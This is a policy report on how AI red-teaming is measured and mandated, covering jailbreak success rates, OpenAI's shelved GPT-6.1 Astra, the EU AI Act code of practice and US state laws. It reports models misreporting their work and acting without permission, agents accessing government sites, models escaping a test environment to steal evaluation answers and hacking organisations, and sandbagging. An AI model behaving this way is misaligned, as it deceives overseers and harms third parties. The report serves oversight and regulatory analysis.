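- **Requests differ.** Suppose a model always answers one request in 100 and never answers the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but trying every request 100 times still breaks only 1% of them. For simple repetition with an average rate of 1%, the 63% above is the maximum, and any variation between requests lowers it.
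- **Attackers learn.** Someone who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt may do much better than the formula predicts.
- **Attempts repeat each other.** If a company turns off the randomness in a model's answers, sending the same prompt 300 times amounts to one attempt. Ten prompts with 30 slight variations each are worth more than ten attempts but probably far fewer than 300.
- **Conditions change.** A company may ban an account after several suspicious requests, which makes later attempts harder, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

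The 3/*n* bound also applies only to the kind of attack the company tried. A model could withstand 30,000 English prompts and fail on the first one in another language.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an earlier study of two Llama 2 models, which had concluded that certain settings made the models more vulnerable. The success rate on a single attempt stayed at about 20% at almost every setting. But when the researchers counted a request as broken if any of 49 attempts worked, the rate rose with the randomness of the answers. They found that this rise came from differences between requests. More randomness had lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, and 49 attempts were enough to break requests with a small chance of success.

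### Can anyone compare published success rates?

Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, liken many comparisons in jailbreak studies to a medical trial that judges a new drug by its patients' survival after two years and the old drug by survival after three. In their view, a comparison is sound when the success rates measure the same thing and each measures it accurately.

To meet the first condition, testers have to state what counts as a success, which population of requests they sample from, and what the attacker knows and can do. Many studies don't state these things clearly, and the published code often omits the calculation of the success rate. A reader usually can't correct the comparison later unless the testers kept detailed records of every attempt.

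The accuracy of an attack success rate depends largely on the judge, human or automated, that decides which answers count as successes. Two automated judges, for example, often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may also confuse the model into giving a garbled reply, which the judge then counts as a success. Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

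Comparing two models from the same company is safer, since the company can use the same requests, attackers and judge for both, but the result can still mislead. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak its earlier models, and Astra refused more of them than its predecessors did. OpenAI points out that the older models were expected to score low because the prompts were designed to beat them. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the test shows that the new defences work beyond the attacks Astra trained on, but not how Astra would do against an attacker that had studied it for as long as these had studied the older models.

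Two red-teaming exercises can be hard to compare even when the teams report the same number of hours. *Red-teaming: Why it's both imperfect & essential*, a blog post by a practitioner, describes the choice between testing one kind of attack thoroughly and many kinds briefly. It gives the example of a team that spends all its time on one type of web attack and learns nothing about whether the model would help build a phishing site. Two exercises on the same model can differ so much in scope, access and time that neither team can build on the other's findings.

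Published success rates from different companies are therefore a poor guide to which model is safer. A company can still use such rates to track its own models if it keeps the test the same. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that red-teaming doesn't always need a rate. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which is often all a developer needs to know before fixing it.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

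None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had led a company to withhold a model, but OpenAI withheld one in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report, cited a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

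*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Journal, gives the most detailed account of the reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it wrote better and could complete harder tasks without help.

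So test results can stop a release, even when the new model is more capable than the one it would replace. That is strong evidence that companies don't test only for show. But Zeff called the case rare, and several details limit what it proves about red-teaming mandates.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the model had crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework, then withheld an update because of behaviour for which the framework had no threshold. The framework tracks three areas, and dishonesty towards users isn't one of them. The important tests measured alignment, which is how well a model does what people want. They checked whether the model would stay within its task and report honestly, which testers can do without playing an attacker.

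OpenAI's standard was also unclear to outsiders. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Jain telling reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The news reports gave no score for the model and no figure for the bar. Jain's comparison suggests that the bar was the predecessor's performance. If so, a company whose previous model was less honest could have released the same model and reported an improvement.

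The decision also followed a summer of incidents. Two of OpenAI's models had taken part in a breach of Hugging Face, and the company didn't find out for a week. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks, which contributed to the delay of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company hadn't intended. IANS notes that the reports don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra was involved in that access. But OpenAI had just seen its models act without permission, so it had good reason to take a bad score on that behaviour seriously. The same score a year earlier might not have stopped the release. The decision was probably also easier because OpenAI already had a new model on the market, GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks before.

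### Should developers mark their own exam?

Companies argue that developers know their systems best. At OpenAI, internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test because, Ahmad and colleagues explain, they see the early results and know how the company built the model and what it is likely to be able to do. This kind of knowledge can save time, according to Microsoft's team, because some attacks hide a forbidden request in a code that only large models can read and aren't worth trying on small ones. Developers can also test a version that doesn't refuse requests, which outsiders often can't get.

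Secrecy can also improve a test. If a company publishes all its questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some questions and keeping the rest hidden, so outside experts can judge the test's quality without spoiling it.

Critics object that the developer designs the test, grades it and profits from a pass. In biology, OpenAI decided which skills mattered, commissioned or chose the questions, set the thresholds and interpreted the scores. Ahmad and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they bring in outsiders partly to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". But OpenAI also chooses the outsiders and decides which version of the model they see.

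Astra's biology results give some support to each side. At the High level, OpenAI made choices that went against its commercial interest. It counted refusals as correct and accepted the stricter classification even though one test pointed the other way. It is considering retiring two of the tests Astra passed because they may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, but retiring them wouldn't release Astra from the High safeguards. At the Critical level, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests and concluded that Astra was below the threshold on the new set. The new tests may well be better, as OpenAI believes, but they use unpublished data and the company expects to revise the thresholds, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether the tests are better or just easier.

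Companies' knowledge of their own models is a convincing reason to let them design the tests. It is a much weaker reason to let them set the pass mark, because knowing how a model works doesn't tell a company how much risk other people should have to accept. OpenAI's rule about the 80th percentile of experts, for example, requires no inside knowledge of the model, so an outside body could fix that threshold before the test and leave the questions to the company. Some outside evaluators already work inside the companies and could check the scoring.

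## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to follow protocols still to be written

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires companies to run tests, whereas the American order only made them report whatever tests they had run. The requirement is in Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable general models.

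A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act therefore covers some efficient developers that the order would not have covered.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the central sentence, which tells developers to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". Nobody had agreed on such protocols when the legislators adopted it.

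### Article 55 phrase by phrase

"Perform" is an instruction to test, so a company that runs no tests breaks the law.

"Standardised protocols and tools" is harder to apply. The Act uses a different word, "harmonised", for official European standards, so a company could argue that any public and widely used test qualifies. Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a developer must keep, supports this reading because it requires results on the basis of "available public evaluation protocols and tools or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". Where no public protocol exists, a company can apparently use its own method and describe it.

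The protocols must also reflect "the state of the art", which the Act doesn't define. The EU's code of practice, which developers may follow to show compliance, defines it as the forefront of research "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If that definition applies to Article 55, a test has to be both standardised and ahead of what the industry accepts. Few tests can be both, because a standards body usually needs years to agree on a method.

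The phrase "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" also requires the company to attack the model and keep a record. The company must give that record on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, but Article 55 doesn't require it to publish anything. Annex XI gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing, which suggests that the EU term is broader. Because the Act requires testing of "the model", a company that attacks only its finished chatbot, with every filter switched on, arguably hasn't tested what the Act requires.

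The testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that finds a serious danger has to reduce it. But Article 55 sets no limit on the risk that may remain.

Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that companies should test a model, particularly before its first release, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, and "as appropriate" could allow a company to rely entirely on its own staff.

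Company B, the hypothetical developer whose only test was typing 50 questions about biological weapons into its chatbot, complied with the American order. It would probably breach Article 55, but the AI Office would have to show that 50 questions fall short of the state of the art, and it has no official standard to cite.

### How the wording arose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act, written before ChatGPT existed, contained no testing duty for general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add one, calling for "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" and extensive testing during development.

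National governments were divided. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for such models. They preferred codes of conduct, which would at first carry no penalties.

In the deal negotiators reached on 9 December 2023, Parliament got a binding duty that included adversarial testing. It announced that its members had also insisted on letting developers rely on codes of practice until harmonised standards appeared. The reference to independent experts remained only in the recital. The result looks like a compromise that gave one side the obligation and the other a flexible way to meet it. It also let legislators finish the law without settling how to test a model.

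### A standard, a code or another way

In EU product law, legislators often state a goal in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical details. If the Commission accepts the resulting standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law, so the regulator has to show otherwise.

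Article 55 gives developers three routes.

| Route | Who writes the method | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | A presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice | Experts appointed by the Commission, with input from companies and others | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists |
| Other means | The developer | Nothing until it convinces the Commission that its method is adequate |

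The first route was unavailable when the duties began, because the Commission's request for AI standards covered only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission had made that request in May 2023, before the Act contained any duties for general-purpose models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, still describes the choice as signing the code or meeting its terms another way.

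The code was also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect. This was still better than in the United States, where reports were due six months before the guidelines.

Developers bear most of the legal risk from the missing standard. A company has to choose a method, pay for the tests and release the model before it learns whether the Commission considers the method adequate. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the code's signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But the code itself says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

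The Commission also bears some of the risk. To fine a company for bad testing, it would have to show a breach that was at least negligent, and the company could challenge the decision in court, where its lawyers could argue that competent experts disagree about the right test. The open wording that leaves careful companies unsure what to do could therefore also help a careless one defend itself.

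### What the code requires of a test

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. They chaired the expert groups that drafted the chapter. A signatory must write a safety framework and follow this procedure before it releases a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four always count: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
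2. Write scenarios that describe how each risk could lead to harm.
3. Test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the estimate with the company's own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin.
5. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards or restrict the model, and assess it again.

The third step lists red-teaming as one example of a testing method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people. The list doesn't itself require red-teaming, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and an appendix to the code requires companies to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and further training that removes refusals.

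The same appendix requires the tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a test of biological knowledge, this roughly means that a high score reflects real knowledge rather than leaked answers, that the score gives some indication of what the model could do in a laboratory, and that another team could repeat the test and get a similar result. The code does not specify how to prove that a test has these qualities.

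The rules on elicitation are more specific. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it tools similar to those it will have once deployed. They must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the practices of eight developers with this part of the code. It recorded practices including flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and weapons tests scored on five attempts per question. Extra attempts raise a model's score, just as they raise an attack success rate. The duty to match a real attacker favours allowing several attempts, since an attacker can usually try again, but the code doesn't set a number.

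The report that a company must send to the AI Office combines capability evaluations and safeguard tests. In it, the company must compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This gives officials the baseline without safeguards that they need to interpret a low failure rate.

### Testers, time and samples

Testing teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The code suggests three ways to show this expertise: a PhD or equivalent research record, a published evaluation method that others use or have reviewed, or three years of relevant work. Specialists at Microsoft or Anthropic would easily qualify, but most of the crowdworkers Anthropic hired in 2022 would not. A qualified team could still use crowdworkers for part of a test.

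The team must have adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough computing power, engineering support and time. Unlike earlier mandates, the code gives a number for the time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, which covers designing the test, fixing errors in it, running it and analysing the results.

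Twenty days is an example, not a minimum, so a company could defend a shorter test. But it would have to explain why, and an official could use 20 days as a starting point. The figure also covers only the length of the test, not the amount of work, so one person testing for four weeks would meet it, just as 20 people would.

The reporting rules guard against cherry-picked examples like those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. A signatory must give the AI Office all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

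A sample of five answers will often miss a problem. If an automated judge marks 10% of answers wrongly, the chance that five random answers include at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 50 answers, it is above 99%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, so the rule should work if its staff have time to check.

Signatories don't have to publish most of this information. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive details. The code therefore imposes strong duties to test and report, but only a weak duty to publish.

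### When a company needs outside evaluators

The recital mentions external testing only vaguely, but the code requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model unless one of two conditions applies.

The first is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. This requires that the company foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the new model score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and that nothing else known about it suggest a material increase in risk.

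If a company has fully assessed a large model and then releases a smaller one that scores lower on everything, it can probably skip outside evaluation of the smaller one. If its next model scores the same on manipulation but much higher on virology, it needs outside evaluators for biological risk, though perhaps not for manipulation. A developer whose new model is its most capable yet will rarely qualify for this exception on all four risks.

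One weakness of the exception is that a model on the market before the code appeared can serve as the reference even if it never went through the code's procedure. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but these conditions are less demanding than a full assessment.

The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. The search has to start early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it fails, the company must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is realistic, because few people are qualified to test a frontier model for weapons risks. But the code doesn't quantify the uncertainty, so a company could acknowledge it briefly and still release the model.

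### The code against the seven points

| Point | Article 55 and its recital | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model | The model, its safeguards, and the tools it is likely to have in use |
| Threat model | Systemic risks | Four named risks, with scenarios that the company writes |
| Testers | Internal or external, as appropriate | Qualified staff and outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
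| Access | Nothing | Adequate access, including the least restricted version where appropriate |
| Effort | Nothing | Adequate time and resources, with 20 business days as an example |
| Measure of success | Nothing | Measurable risk levels that the company defines |
| What follows from a failure | The company must reduce the risk | No release until the company finds the risk acceptable |

The chapter addresses the seven points more completely than any other mandate from 2023 to 2025. CSET called it "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Company B would fail on several points because it tested only one of the four risks, ignored the unguarded model and hired no outside evaluators.

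The draft NIST guidance of January 2025 covered much of the same material as the EU code, but only as advice. A company that signs the EU code and then ignores it risks an investigation.

The sixth point remains the weakest. A company must define measurable levels of risk for each of the four named dangers, including at least one level that its model has not reached, and justify where it sets the limit. Two companies could set different limits and both comply. One might stop when a model helps novices in a laboratory study, and the other only when a model matches a trained virologist. The last two rows of the table depend on each other, so a company that defines success leniently also weakens the consequence of failing.

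### What the drafters removed, and who signed

The experts wrote three drafts before the final version. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks every signatory had to assess. In the final text, discrimination is only an example of what a company should consider when looking for further risks.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for the most capable models, against ten in the final chapter. Several commitments became parts of others, so the lower count alone means little. The loss of the key performance indicators matters more. The third draft replaced them with stronger reporting commitments and said not to expect them in the final code. Officials could have compared a company's results with the indicators. Reporting gives them more information about each test, but they have to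 judge for themselves whether the test was good enough.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. According to the European Commission's list, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act.

The Commission promised that the code would increase legal certainty, while Meta complained that it reduced it. Both had a point. The code specifies which risks to assess, when to hire outsiders and what to report, none of which Article 55 makes clear. But it also repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", and its definition sets that standard above normal industry practice, so a company that copies its rivals' best methods might still fall short.

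Article 55 still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the code, and in practice the code may apply too. Officials judging a company's own method will probably compare it with the code, the only detailed text available, as the Future of Life Institute did when it held signatories and non-signatories to the same appendix. Private groups have also built on the code. METR (2025), for example, used it to write a free safety framework template that any developer can copy.

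### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

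The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to take corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office used its powers quickly. According to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* listed cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the topics covered.

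On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays her remarks from Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

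Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many safety incidents had happened, where those incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

All these steps are inquiries. By late November 2026, the Commission had apparently neither publicly found a company's testing inadequate nor imposed a fine. Three months is a short time for a first investigation, so this doesn't show that enforcement has failed. But until the Commission makes such a finding, companies have no official example of inadequate adversarial testing.

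Staffing may slow the work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on matters including model testing.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers made a related complaint in an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results. The Act already lets the AI Office demand access to a model and test it, but the office needs people who can run the tests, and it would face the same unsettled questions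 of method as the companies.

### When the test itself does harm

The incidents behind the Commission's questions showed that testing a model can itself cause harm, a problem Article 55 doesn't address. The Next Web reported that the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

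Capability evaluations therefore caused the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. The models tested also had few restrictions, and the code asks testers to remove restrictions. It is less clear whether the Act covers the damage. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

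Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some support, explaining that a developer can put a model on the market, in the legal sense, by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Article 55 could therefore bind a company whose staff use an unreleased frontier model every day. A model that has only been run in tests is a harder case, because nobody has put it into service.

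The code goes further than the Act here. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. A signatory could break that commitment even if a court decided that the Act didn't apply to the test, though it is uncertain whether the Commission could then fine the company.

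### Why the EU postponed other duties but not this one

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital rules. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

In its proposal of November 2025, the Commission cited the lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems as a reason, along with delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that check products. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight member states had given the Commission their contact points for supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so. The Commission also proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the two dates as final deadlines.

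Article 55 had no harmonised standard either, yet its duties still applied. There are three likely reasons. The duties for general-purpose models had already been in force for months when the Commission proposed the delay, so postponing them would have meant suspending existing law. Developers of these models also had the code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems had no equivalent. Finally, the AI Office enforces Article 55 directly, so enforcement did not depend on 27 governments appointing enforcers.

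With no agreed testing method, the EU is waiting for a standard before it applies the duty to high-risk systems. It already applies the duty to the most capable models, relying on a code that experts wrote in less than a year. If it had waited for a standard for those models too, a developer of a model that can find and exploit software flaws would have no legal duty in Europe to test it until 2027 at the earliest.

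### Flexibility or uncertainty?

Defenders of the open wording can argue that tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI retired the two Critical-level biology tests for Astra, and a law that named them in 2024 would have kept companies running them after they had stopped being useful. The code can also adapt to new evaluation methods, unlike a fixed protocol. A signatory has to update its report to the AI Office if better methods cast serious doubt on its earlier conclusion that a model's risks were acceptable, and generally every six months for its most capable models.

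The same feature makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough. Suppose a developer tests a model in January with the best methods it can find and releases it in March. In April, researchers publish a training method that reveals far more dangerous ability. When the AI Office asks about the tests in October, they are no longer at the forefront. Under the code, the developer must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", but it can't be sure if that means four weeks or four months, or if it should have withdrawn the model in the meantime.

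Officials would have similar difficulty proving that a company with 30 qualified testers and a long report chose the wrong method, though they can easily establish that a company never tested for cyber risks, or hired no outside evaluators and gave no reason. The open wording is therefore likely to be enforceable against companies that do almost nothing, and much less so against those that test seriously but set a standard that is easy to meet.

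On balance, the EU was right to leave the choice of test open in 2024, since any protocol it wrote then would have soon become outdated. It has less reason to leave developers guessing how officials interpret the Act's wording. Dozens of companies have now told the AI Office how they test. The office could publish, without naming anyone, which practices it considers adequate and which it doesn't. Developers would then have real examples to follow years before a harmonised standard is likely to exist, and the office could revise them as methods improved.

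## American rules since the order was revoked in January 2025

After President Trump revoked the 2023 order, American lawmakers worked around the lack of an agreed way to red-team a model. Three states told developers to publish their own methods and keep to them. The federal government set up its own test for one danger, hacking, and invited companies to take it. In late 2026, the White House got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors.

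### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers and policy experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

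Newsom signed the resulting law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the revoked order, but it also counts any later training. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics
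- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework

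The duty to test is indirect. No clause orders a developer to run a test, and the word "red-teaming" doesn't appear. But a developer's framework has to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, adding safeguards, and reviewing both before a release, and the developer then has to follow it. A developer that commits in its framework to having biologists test every model would therefore break the law by skipping that testing.

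The law treats outside review the same way, requiring the framework to describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties but setting no minimum. A developer could probably write that it brings in outsiders when it sees a need, then report that none took part. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed that requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left it out.

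The definition of catastrophic risk affects which tests are relevant. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, where a model gave expert-level help with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Two details matter for testers:

- **Public information doesn't count.** If a model only repeats what a reader could find elsewhere in much the same form, the law sees no catastrophic risk. A count of forbidden answers therefore isn't enough, because someone also has to check what the answers add to public sources.
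- **Cyberattacks count only if the model acts largely on its own.** A test of whether a person can trick a chatbot into writing malicious code says little about that risk, while a test of an agent that breaks into networks unaided is directly relevant.

In SB 53, California's legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it set no standard format for reporting tests. The law only encourages developers to match the industry's best practice. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general rewrite the law's key definitions by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version replaced this power with recommendations to the legislature from the state's Department of Technology.

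### A weak method, openly described

SB 53 can require very little of a developer. Suppose Company B, the hypothetical developer whose only test was to type 50 questions about biological weapons into its chatbot, is large enough for the law's main duties to apply. It publishes a framework that classifies a model as dangerous if it answers more than five of the 50 questions. The framework covers the other topics in a few sentences each and states that the company doesn't currently use outside testers. Company B then runs its test and reports that the chatbot refused all 50 questions.

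Company B appears to have complied with the testing requirements. The attorney general could object if the framework ignored cyberattacks or loss of control, but Company B could fix that by adding an equally weak test for each.

Company A promises more than Company B, committing in its framework to five months of testing by biologists, security specialists and outside evaluators. A rival then releases a stronger model, and Company A cuts its testing to three months. It has still tested far more than Company B, but it has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

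The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less than they intend to do. Anthropic, for example, keeps a compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws separate from its voluntary safety policy, which can go further. This separation is reasonable, since a company may want to try a practice before it is legally bound to it. The compliance framework sets out what the company is legally required to do.

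A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Company A could have amended its framework to allow three months of testing and explained that it needed to keep up with competitors. The law doesn't define an adequate justification or specify whether the old or the new version binds the company during those 30 days.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, although a company can commit several violations. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more, especially if its own published framework shows that it broke a promise.

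### New York adds rulemaking and Illinois adds audits

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. Few differences affect testing.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | Same as California |
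| Outside review | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit |
| Who can add reporting duties | The legislature | A state office, by regulation | The legislature |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced a stricter 2025 version before that version took effect. The new text drops the requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included.

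New York's main addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could use this power to require every developer to state which version of a model it tested, who tested it, how many hours they spent and how many attempts they made, though it probably couldn't prescribe a particular test. Company B would then have to publish its figure of 50 questions in the same format as Company A's five months. Developers would gain much less from a vague report, and none would be forced to use a test that might soon be out of date.

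Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Act, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

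The Illinois audit has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which the law doesn't define. In American accounting, the phrase refers to established rules for examining a company's financial statements. Those rules can help an AI auditor gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but they don't cover how to judge a jailbreak test. Financial auditors also check a company's figures against accounting rules that the company didn't write, whereas the Illinois auditor checks compliance with a law that, on testing, mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework.

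An auditor at Company B would therefore confirm that it asked 50 questions and got 50 refusals. The auditor could recommend improvements only to the company's compliance, and would have no clear basis for calling the test itself inadequate. But if Company B had asked only 30 questions and reported 50, the auditor would have a good chance of finding out. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, so there is some time to develop a better standard, but the law doesn't assign that work to anyone.

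### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should put its law, SB 53, into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that a government may lock in bad rules if it acts too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

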